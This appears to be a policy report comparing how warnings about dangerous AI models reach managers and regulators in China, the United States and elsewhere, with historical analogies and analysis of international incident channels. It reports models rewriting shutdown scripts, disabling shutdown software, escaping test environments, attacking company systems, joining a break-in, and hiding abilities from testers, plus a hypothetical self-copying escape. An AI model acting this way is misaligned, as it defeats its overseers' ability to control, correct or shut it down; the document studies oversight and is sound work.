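All these warnings concern AI in general, and most of the examples come from abroad. None is about a Chinese company releasing a dangerous model or a ministry approving one. Similarly, Kurchatov could warn Khrushchev that hydrogen bombs endangered the whole world, while the fault in one ministry's reactor went uncorrected for years. General warnings seem to reach the regulator, but that doesn't show much about what would happen to an engineer with evidence against a particular product.

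### Would the party fear losing control?

The Chinese Communist Party has spent decades making sure no rival organisation can challenge it, so it has an obvious reason to worry about machines that ignore instructions. On this argument, China's leaders should want to hear about such behaviour early, and their own interest in control would lead them to protect people who report it. Xi's call for AI to be reliable and controllable is consistent with this, as is the framework's insistence on human control.

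Critics say the government has used its power over AI mostly to police speech. James Zhang and colleagues cite scholars who see content safety as the common thread in China's AI rules, and an Asia Society analysis that ranks control of information as the government's top priority. State-linked testing shows a similar pattern. According to a summary by AI Safety in China, a November 2025 CAICT report found that foreign evaluations emphasise frontier risks while Chinese ones focus more on domestic laws, policies and values. The report ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because the harm would be very severe but seemed unlikely soon. ChinAI noticed that CAICT's safety benchmark had covered an "appeal for power" in April 2024 but a year later reported only on hallucination, models' tendency to make things up.

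The criticism was more convincing in 2025 than it is now. TC260 has since described models that resist shutdown, and regulators have acted on hazards unrelated to speech. In early 2026 many Chinese companies and local governments adopted OpenClaw, an open-source agent that carries out tasks on a user's computer. Central regulators quickly restricted it in state-owned companies and government agencies. The national computer emergency team warned that it might misinterpret instructions and delete emails or important production data. CAICT has tested 15 Chinese coding models for misuse and rated two high risk. People without expertise got working attack code from them in 32.7 per cent of attempts at one task.

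The rules on speech also created a system that the government could use for other dangers. Companies already register their models and submit them for assessment before release. Adding tests of whether a model helps with weapons or resists shutdown would be simpler than building a new system, and James Zhang and colleagues recommend something close to this. An employee's warning about those dangers would then affect whether the company got permission to launch, as a warning about banned content does today.

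A more serious weakness of the control argument is that it concerns what leaders want, while warnings have to pass through people who want other things. After SARS, China's leaders wanted early news of any new virus, but officials in Wuhan kept their first Covid cases out of the national reporting system. For an AI company, the equivalents are managers with a release date to meet and perhaps a local government that has invested in the company.

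Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed a law that would let the State Council suspend the development or use of AI systems that threaten human survival, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. Zhou concedes that Chinese legal scholars disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law now. The suspension power would suit a leadership afraid of losing control, but the State Council would have to learn about the danger in time to use it. If the model were still inside a laboratory, that information would have to come from the people working on it.

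## What can be seen inside AI labs in China and elsewhere

Managers at an AI company usually learn that a model is dangerous before any official does, so the company's own rules for testing and release matter as much as the government's. Chinese companies began to publish more of these rules in late 2026. But a published rule doesn't show that the company follows it, or that an employee who objects to a release can get it changed. Evidence of what happens in practice is scarce for Chinese labs. There is more for American labs, though some of it is discouraging.

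### One model's route through DeepSeek's policy

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou that lets anyone download its models, published a 12-page summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026. The policy is a frontier safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities an AI developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Cheng (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* ("DeepSeek rewrites the rules: not every model can be open source"), lists the four dangers the framework covers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers concentrates on almost the same four, so DeepSeek may have been writing for European regulators as well as Chinese ones.

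DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest open-weight model and with frontier models. A model weaker than the best open-weight one is at level L1, one that at least matches it but falls short of the frontier is at L2, and one that reaches the frontier is at L3. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company sets the level separately for each danger, because a model with ordinary scores overall may still be unusually good at hacking.

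Suppose DeepSeek has a new model with the scores below. The numbers are invented, and a higher score means a more dangerous ability.

| Danger | Best open-weight model | Frontier | New model | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 80 | 70 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological | 50 | 75 | 45 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 55 | 70 | 50 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 65 | 35 | L1 |

DeepSeek's testers check which attacks the model can carry out, whether it tends to attempt them, and whether safeguards reduce the danger enough. Tendencies matter because a model that can deceive people is less worrying if it shows no tendency to do so. The testers then estimate the severity and likelihood of the remaining risk, record their uncertainty, and assess how much the release would add to the danger, by itself and cumulatively. Because the model is at L2 for cyberattacks, they must also compare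 this estimate with the company's red lines, the risks it will not accept.

DeepSeek decides separately whether to offer the imagined model on its servers and whether to release the weights. It can filter requests and answers on its servers, so it might put the model online but keep the weights private. People who download the weights don't get the filters, so the testers must test the model again for all four dangers with the filters off.

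A recent test suggests how much difference the filters make. DeepSeek had commissioned Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, to evaluate one of its models, and Concordia published its report on 25 November. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12 per cent of trials with filters and 40 per cent without them. The filters therefore prevented

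(40 − 12) / 40 = 70 per cent

of the attempts, and none of that protection goes with the downloaded weights. A month earlier, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), a Chinese safety group found that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than its predecessors but could still disable software meant to shut it down.

Before DeepSeek releases a high-risk model's weights, it must apply safeguards, preferably ones that still work after the model is downloaded, such as training it to refuse certain requests. The company must also consider a staged release and get explicit approval from its new ethics committee. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, it can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to ifeng Tech's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026) ("DeepSeek publishes AI systemic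 risk policy").

If the committee approves, DeepSeek publishes a model card that describes the model, summarizes the test results and gives the reasons for releasing it. Afterwards the company follows public reports about the model and accepts feedback.

### What DeepSeek leaves to judgement

DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits. It may release the weights of an L3 model only if an analysis finds a margin of safety between the remaining risk and the red line. An engineer who thinks the margin is too thin therefore has no agreed number to cite. The company must document the margin internally, but according to ChinaTechNews it has not promised to publish the full analysis, so outsiders may see only a summary.

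The levels also shift as other companies release models. If a rival released weights that scored 75 on cyberattacks, the imagined model would drop from L2 to L1 with its own score unchanged, and the policy would no longer require the committee's approval. This is reasonable in that withholding a model does little good when criminals can already download a better one. But every company that follows this reasoning raises the baseline for the next, a drift much like the one Vaughan described at NASA. DeepSeek's testers must record a release's cumulative contribution to risk, which could limit the drift if the committee takes it seriously.

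The committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. (Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* calls the safety team "security"; the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either.) If each group supplied one member, the safety, legal and policy teams would have three of the seven seats, and management and the teams that build and run the models and products would have the other four. The company can invite outside experts when it thinks they are needed.

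DeepSeek also requires the teams that test models to be organisationally independent of the teams that release them. This is better than letting developers evaluate their own work, but both groups still work for the same executives.

China's research ethics rules make committees like DeepSeek's responsible for receiving complaints, so the company's engineers now at least have somewhere to take them. Public accounts of DeepSeek's policy mention no protection for engineers who complain. The committee is also too new to have shown that it can stop a release the company badly wants. Liu Xiaojie (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* ("DeepSeek's strongest models face stricter review before open release"), doubts that voluntary promises will always hold when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

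### 857 releases and 31 results

Leading Chinese AI companies have released most of their models without publishing safety results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a count by SemiAnalysis, an American research firm. The count covers 857 models that nine companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to only 31 specific models, and nine of those had results available by launch. It found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models.

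For open-weight models, the figure of nine is more worrying than the 31. A result published a month after launch may help researchers, but by then thousands of people may have copied the model. Other laboratories also lose the chance to check their own systems for the same fault.

The count covers only published results, and the companies may have run tests whose results they kept private. China's 2023 regulation requires an assessment but doesn't require companies to publish it. The percentage also depends on how many models a company releases. If a company tests its main model thoroughly, publishes the results, and then releases nine smaller versions without separate reports, its disclosure rate is 10 per cent, even though it has reported on the model most likely to be dangerous. A fair comparison would need the same count for American companies, including their minor releases and their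 models from 2021.

Some models are tested without the results being published in full. According to ChinAI, CAICT, the state think tank that tests Chinese models, mostly didn't say which model produced which result. Anonymity may persuade companies to take part, and those that learn of a fault can fix it. But a hospital or bank choosing between models can't tell which to avoid. This is close to what the channelling claim predicts.

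MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up, was more open about its M4 model. In *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, Ma (2026) reports the company's claim that M4 could break published encryption schemes that nobody was known to have broken. The company also said that M4 could escape from a sealed test environment and attack MiniMax's systems, which led it to strengthen them. MiniMax restricted some of these abilities in the public version and planned to offer them separately to a small group of Chinese research institutions.

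If this account is accurate, someone at MiniMax noticed a danger and reported it, and managers acted on it and told the public. It is one of the clearest Chinese examples of all four steps. Still, the account comes from the company through a state newspaper, and a list of frightening abilities also helps advertise the model. There is no indication in it of whether anyone at MiniMax wanted to hold the model back entirely.

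A developer may delay a release for reasons other than caution. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, first offered its Kimi K3.1 Pro model only through its own service. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows new models on his blog, quotes the company's promise to release the weights by 4 November. Moonshot set that date in advance, which suggests it was following a commercial timetable more than waiting on a test that the model might fail.

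Open weights allow outsiders to examine a model without the developer's permission. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, evaluated GLM-5.2 from Zhipu, a Beijing company that now calls itself Z.ai. It found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of comparable American models. The model resisted some kinds of manipulation better than other Chinese open-weight models did. Such checks are especially useful because, as the Carnegie Endowment observed in June 2025, China's AI safety association did not appear to be set up to test frontier models itself. But foreign testers can learn only how the model behaves, not whether an engineer warned about that behaviour before launch.

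### Grades for whistleblowing

The most systematic comparison of how companies treat internal warnings is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, asked seven experts, including Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing, to grade nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Three of the four indicators behind the governance grade concern whistleblowing: whether the company publishes its policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. The fourth concerns the company's structure.

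| Company | Country | Overall grade | Governance grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | United States | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | United States and Britain | C | C− |
| Meta | United States | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | China | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− | D− |
| xAI | United States | F | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | F |
| Mistral | France | F | F |

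The Chinese companies scored badly, but so did two companies in democracies. On the index's scale, where an A is worth 4 points, the five American companies average 1.78 overall and the three Chinese companies average 0.74, a gap of about 1 point. The gap between Anthropic and xAI, the highest- and lowest-scoring American companies, is about 2 points. On this evidence, an engineer choosing an employer would learn more from a company's name than from its country.

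The reviewers found no clear whistleblowing channel at any of the three Chinese firms. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer the institute's survey, which had 16 questions on whistleblowing, so they may have internal rules that the reviewers never saw. That explanation is less convincing for Z.ai, which answered the survey and still received an F for governance. The grades predate DeepSeek's risk policy, which would probably improve its grade for safety frameworks. However, a committee that approves releases does not give staff a protected channel for complaints.

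Meta's case shows that a written policy is not enough. The reviewers thought its whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but found that the company undermined it by enforcing an agreement not to criticise Meta and suppressing dissent in other ways. A company without a policy might, in principle, treat its critics better, but outsiders would have trouble finding out because concerns that managers resolve privately leave little public trace.

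### Staff voices in Chinese labs

Researchers at Chinese labs comment in public so rarely that a blog post by one of them, Liu Shengyu, attracted wide attention. Liu writes the low-level code that runs DeepSeek's models efficiently on chips. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Irene Zhang, 2026) translates parts of the post, which he published on 13 September 2026. He expected AI to match him at his job within a year. He kept working because he thought rival companies would build the same systems even if he slacked off or deliberately obstructed DeepSeek's training.

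Liu described two possible futures, communism or rule by a few technology companies, and cut short the passage on communism, writing "I'm worried this won't clear the censors". He evidently felt free to say that the AI race was cruel and that engineers were helping to make themselves redundant. But he expressed distrust only of Anthropic and OpenAI, which takes little courage for a DeepSeek employee. The post is good evidence that Chinese engineers feel the pressure of competition too, but it does not show what would happen to one who wrote that a DeepSeek model was unsafe.

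Limits on travel may also discourage people from speaking up. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had to hand over their passports. The apparent purpose was to protect trade secrets and prevent foreign companies from recruiting staff, rather than to silence warnings. But researchers who can't attend foreign conferences have fewer chances to discuss worrying results with peers, and they have a strong reason to avoid a quarrel with their employer if it holds their passports.

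No researcher at a leading Chinese lab seems to have resigned publicly over safety. This is weak evidence that they are content, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose two labs each employ 20 people who are seriously worried. At one, each has a 10 per cent chance of going public in a given year, and at the other, where speaking is riskier, the chance is 0.5 per cent. The probability that nobody goes public is

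0.9^20 ≈ 12 per cent

at the first lab and

0.995^20 ≈ 90 per cent

at the second. A quiet year at the first lab would be mildly reassuring. At the second it would mean almost nothing, because a quiet year is likely however worried the staff are.

Private channels for raising safety concerns may work better than the public silence suggests. Chinese companies have contacts with ministries and state testing centres, and an engineer may find it easier to persuade a manager in private than in a blog post. But the Soviet files that recorded private warnings became public only years later, and there is no comparable public record for Chinese AI labs.

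### Dismissals and resignations in the United States

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was the job.

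Both accounts could be partly true. The company may have a genuine rule against sharing certain information, and the researchers may have broken it while doing useful safety work. For the colleagues who remain, the company's motive may matter less than the fact that three people who worked on safety lost their jobs. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way the company had communicated the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Thiokol's engineers, under orders not to talk, faced a similar problem.

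Other researchers left by choice. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. It also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, while considering current models low-risk. Hubinger said this while working for the company, which suggests that its senior staff can express serious fears in public. It is weaker evidence of how a junior employee who wanted to stop a particular model would be treated.

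David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026) includes OpenAI's reply that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary. On 8 October, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) advised others to leave too. A resignation can alert the public, as Coxon's did. But once the most worried people have left, fewer of those who see the next test result will be inclined to object.

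Dissent in these cases became public within days or weeks, and employers rather than police punished it. Challenger differed from the Soviet and Chinese cases in the same way. An American researcher who dissents may lose salary, shares and professional friends. These losses are serious, but the researcher can usually find other work in the field and keep speaking out, unlike Sakharov's successors in a closed programme.

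### Outside checks and legal protection

METR also published a critical review of Anthropic in October 2026, *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic omitted from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

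Anthropic let METR, an outside group, see unflattering material and publish an unfavourable opinion of it. The Soviet reactor institutes gave the Steinberg commission no such access. But METR's access depended on Anthropic's permission, and the public couldn't read all the examples. Open weights let a tester examine the model itself more freely, while METR's access gave it a better view of how the company managed the risk.

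California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the largest models to retaliate against certain employees who report a substantial danger of catastrophe, or a violation of the law, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person within the company. The biggest companies must also provide an anonymous internal channel, update the person who used it every month, and report to senior officers and directors at least once a quarter. These requirements address a weakness in many of the older cases, where a warning reached an office and went no further.

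The law gives special protection only to employees whose work is assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents, so a chip programmer who noticed a fault might have to rely on more general employment law. The protection also covers only reports to listed recipients, and a private evaluator such as METR is not on the list. An employee may therefore be safer reporting to a prosecutor than discussing a technical doubt with the outside experts most able to resolve it.

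Public officials can also act on their own, as they did after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026. Two OpenAI models had taken part, and Hugging Face investigated with the help of a Chinese model, according to CFR, an American foreign policy think tank. The newsletter Last Week in AI reports that two members of Congress then introduced a bill requiring companies to be able to shut down their models, and 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the incident. OpenAI published new development standards in August and disclosed that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks. OpenAI might not have been able to keep the break-in secret, because the victim was another company.

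### Who can stop the work?

American labs have recently paused work to their own disadvantage. OpenAI paused for two weeks in the summer, and Liu Xiaojie reports that the company announced on 18 November that it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards. Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January to gain time for safeguards. No Chinese lab has announced a comparable pause in training, though DeepSeek and MiniMax have set limits on what they release.

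The executives who chose these pauses are also responsible for output, and they could decide against the next pause if a competitor is too close behind. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers pointed out that OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisory group, and that it was unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' consent. They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if they approached a red line.

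The table applies the signs that mattered in the historical cases.

| Sign | Chinese labs | American labs |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who does not answer for output has stopped costly work | DeepSeek's committee can refuse a release, but has no known refusals | Companies have paused training, but on executives' decisions |
| People with bad news keep their posts | Almost no public cases either way | Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, but OpenAI dismissed three researchers |
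| A rejected warning can go to another office | Regulators accept complaints, with little protection for the sender | The attorney general, with legal protection for some staff |
| Other labs learn of a fault and why it matters | MiniMax described M4's dangerous abilities, but most releases had no safety report | OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in |
| Outsiders can check the data | They can test open weights, but not see internal records | METR saw some internal records, with Anthropic's permission |

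American labs do better on the third sign, largely because of a state law that is less than a year old. They are not clearly ahead on the first sign, since neither country has an established safety body that has stopped a lab's work against its managers' wishes. The second sign is the hardest to judge. More people are known to have suffered for dissent in America than in China, but only because Americans can make their disputes public.

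### The Gulf, Russia and Asian democracies

The Future of Life Institute did not grade any company from the United Arab Emirates, Russia, India, Japan or South Korea. There is even less evidence about how AI staff raise concerns in these countries than in China, so this section can only compare the conditions they work under. India, Japan and South Korea are democracies, though people often group all five countries with China as "non-Western".

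Companies in democracies and authoritarian states have made similar promises. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, both from Abu Dhabi, signed the same safety commitments as China's Zhipu and South Korea's Naver and Samsung. Naver published a frontier safety framework that year and G42 published one in 2025, and little in either document indicates whether the company is based in a democracy.

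The chairman of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, is also the Emirates' national security adviser and a member of Abu Dhabi's ruling family, so an engineer who took a complaint from the company to the state could be appealing to the same person. Most workers in the Emirates are foreigners, and many have residence permits tied to their jobs, so dismissal can mean leaving the country. The government wants its models to compete abroad, which gives it a reason to listen to specialists, but a specialist it ignores has no free press or independent union to turn to.

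In Russia the state owns just over half of Sber, the bank that develops the GigaChat models. The best recent evidence on how the authorities treat technical specialists comes from hypersonics research. In 2022 and 2023 they arrested three researchers from one institute in Novosibirsk on treason charges. Colleagues protested in an open letter that the institute had checked the men's work for secrets before they presented it. Courts have since given at least two of them long prison sentences. AI researchers have presumably noticed that following the approved procedure did not protect these men, and may hesitate to discuss a dangerous fault with a foreign colleague even with a manager's approval.

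The Asian democracies have courts and newspapers that can take up a warning a lab has rejected, but their laws leave large gaps. India passed a whistleblower act in 2014 but had not brought it into force more than ten years later, and the act covers misconduct by public officials, not private companies. The government's 2025 AI guidelines are voluntary and favour "innovation over restraint". An Indian engineer could take a warning to a journalist, but would have little specific protection against being fired for it.

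Japan has strengthened its whistleblower protections since the nuclear regulator gave Kei Sugaoka's name to TEPCO. Amendments that took effect on 1 December 2026 introduced criminal penalties for dismissing a whistleblower in retaliation. But the law protects only reports of offences under listed statutes, so it may not cover a report that a model hides its abilities from testers. South Korea's whistleblower law also depends on a list of statutes. The country's AI law, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to assess risks and respond to incidents, which at least gives employees a legal duty to cite. But the government has also run a contest to build a national AI model, eliminating teams in successive rounds, so an engineer who asks for another month of tests may put the team's place at risk.

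## What the record means for international agreements on AI

A government can warn another country about a dangerous AI model only if someone in the laboratory has first warned the government. The value of an agreement therefore depends partly on how much it relies on honest reporting inside a closed company or state. Four earlier agreements, three that followed from Chernobyl and one on missiles, relied on such reporting to very different degrees.

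### Four precedents

The first sign of Chernobyl in the West was a radiation alarm at a Swedish nuclear plant on 28 April 1986, two days after the explosion. Moscow announced the accident that evening. By October the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident was in force. It requires a government to immediately tell the IAEA and any country at risk if an accident may send significant amounts of radioactivity across a border. The plant's staff must first tell their government, which decides for itself whether the release is serious enough to report. Notification is voluntary for accidents with nuclear weapons.

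Japan informed the IAEA on the day of the 2011 tsunami. In autumn 2017, however, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium that nobody had reported. Wind calculations pointed to the southern Urals, where the Mayak plant is, but Russia denied that there had been an accident. The amounts reaching Europe were harmless, so Russia could argue that it had no duty to report. The stations could detect the release because radioactivity drifts across borders, whereas no foreign instrument could detect an AI model deceiving its testers.

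The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which plant operators founded in Moscow in 1989, tries to encourage candour by promising to keep its plant reviews confidential. A team from other companies' plants spends two or three weeks at a plant, observing and interviewing staff, then reports to the plant's managers. Members also send each other reports of faults, something the Soviet nuclear ministry refused to do after the Leningrad accident. The reviews work only if staff speak frankly to visitors in front of their employer.

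Outsiders can't easily judge WANO's results because its reports are secret. TEPCO was a member before Fukushima, but reviewers then looked mainly at how well staff ran a plant, not at whether its design could withstand a large tsunami. WANO later added design and emergency planning to its reviews. A similar American body has more influence over its members because a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premium.

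The Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, requires much less of insiders. Every three years each member country writes a report on its civilian power reactors, and the others send questions and discuss the answers in closed meetings. Officials can write the report without consulting a worried engineer, and no inspector checks it. The convention also requires members to keep the regulator effectively separate from any body that promotes nuclear power. Japan was among the first members, but until 2012 its regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

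The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 depended least on the parties' honesty. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They exchanged lists of missiles and sites. Inspectors checked the lists, watched the missiles being destroyed and could at first make up to 20 short-notice visits a year. American inspectors also lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk and checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

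The weak point of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty was that its lists of missiles could be incomplete. In 1990 East Germany revealed that it had SS-23 missiles, a banned type, which the Soviet Union had supplied but not mentioned in the negotiations. The right to inspect ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned cruise missile and left the treaty in 2019.

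The Soviet government destroyed its declared missiles under inspection while it was secretly breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections. Gorbachev wanted to get rid of the missiles, so inspection can't explain the whole difference. But the comparison suggests that a closed state's record of lying is a poor guide to how it will behave when other states can check its compliance.

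AI models are harder to count than missiles. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. The chips used to train it fill large buildings, so they are the closest equivalent to a missile factory.

### Washington and Beijing

The first official American-Chinese talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. In November 2024 the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks lapsed when the American administration changed.

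Experts disagree about what went wrong in Geneva. Brookings, an American think tank, describes a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* blames both sides for relying on generalists and lacking an institution that could evaluate advanced models and act on the results. Both accounts imply that the Chinese delegates could not have said much about a specific fault in a model.

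Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart talks on AI. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the aim was a protocol to keep AI models away from "non-state actors", according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). The two governments can discuss this more easily than their own mistakes, because neither has to admit anything.

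In September the two governments went further and agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical, though the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) noted that the White House had not defined an incident. On 17 November, two days before the leaders met again, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

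Bessent had raised expectations for that meeting, held during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for more coordination to guard against "safety risks" and keep AI under human control.

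Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, quotes the same sentence with "security risks" instead. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security, and an official who reads it as security may see nothing to report through the incident channel until a model attacks someone.

Thorbecke adds that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that Bessent said the leaders agreed AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Talks on chips have been separate. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that American officials kept export controls out of the September discussions. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American restrictions on AI chips among the strains on the relationship after Shenzhen.

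### Wider agreements and a slowdown

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. The proposal emphasised shared development, help for poorer countries and more compatible rules. Such an organisation could spread good testing methods, but the proposal included no inspections or duty to report incidents, so the organisation would reveal little about labs in China or elsewhere.

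The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November 2026, comes closer to addressing the problem. Its six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. But The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Including companies is useful because they can send alerts without waiting for their governments, although they can also decide that an incident isn't serious.

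A Chinese official said at APEC that members had reached a consensus on the safe use of AI (Stan, *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China's Chen Xu says*, 2026). Trump told the same gathering that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain the technology (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). For now, the two countries with the most capable labs have agreed to talk to each other but have not agreed to follow common rules.

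A slowdown would require much more trust. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" that would need China's cooperation. He also wanted to keep the democracies' lead as large as possible and to continue restricting chip exports. China's foreign ministry answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. In *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (The News International, 2026), analyst Lian Jye Su says China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause on American companies' terms. Researcher Gabriel Wagner sees more common ground, because China's new safety framework covers several of the dangers Amodei described.

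Beijing's refusal is understandable whatever it thinks of the danger, because the proposal would have preserved its rival's lead. Even with a fairer offer, it would be hard to know who had slowed down. The incident channel requires a government to report occasional events, but a pause would require it to know what every leading lab was training each week.

### One incident, two routes

Suppose an engineer finds on a Friday evening that an unreleased model has escaped its test environment and left a working copy of itself on a cloud company's servers. Nobody is hurt, and the cloud company hasn't noticed. The table shows how the news would get from the engineer to the other government.

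| Step | American lab | Chinese lab | Where the message could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Engineer tells a manager | Engineer tells a manager | The engineer fears for a job, or takes it for a testing error |
| 2 | Manager tells executives | Manager tells executives or the ethics committee | A release is due |
| 3 | Company tells California's emergency office, normally within 15 days | Company tells the provincial internet regulator, within four hours for a serious network incident | Lawyers or managers decide that it doesn't meet the definition |
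| 4 | California may tell federal agencies | The province tells the national regulator, within an hour for the gravest cases | California has no duty to pass it on, and provincial officials may fear blame |
| 5 | Agencies tell the White House or the Treasury | The regulator tells party leaders and the ministries handling the talks | Nobody is clearly in charge |
| 6 | Washington tells Beijing | Beijing tells Washington | Leaders don't want to reveal a weakness, or nobody answers |

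The Chinese route is faster on paper because rules in force since November 2025 set deadlines in hours for reporting serious cybersecurity incidents. But those rules were written for attacks and failures on networks, so a manager could call the escape a failed experiment. California's SB 53 has a similar gap. It mostly covers incidents that injure or kill people, or in which a model deceives its developer in a way that shows an increased risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue for days about whether the escape of a copy that has harmed nobody qualifies.

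The fourth step is riskier in China, because local officials may hold a report back, as Wuhan's did with the first Covid cases. Both countries have trouble at the fifth step. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* explains that China's internet regulator has a direct line to one of Xi's closest aides but little experience with foreign officials. Bessent's usual counterpart, the vice-premier He Lifeng, is an economic official. A report could be delayed while each country's staff work out who is responsible for phoning the other side.

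Even a chain of fairly reliable people loses many messages. If each of the six steps has an invented 90 per cent chance of success, the other government hears with probability

0.9^6 ≈ 53 per cent

If one of the six steps has only a 50 per cent chance of working, the chance that the whole channel works falls to 0.9^5 × 0.5, or about 30 per cent. Improving the final telephone line from 90 to 100 per cent would raise the original figure only from 53 to 59 per cent, so a government that wants the channel to work should put most of its effort into the earlier steps.

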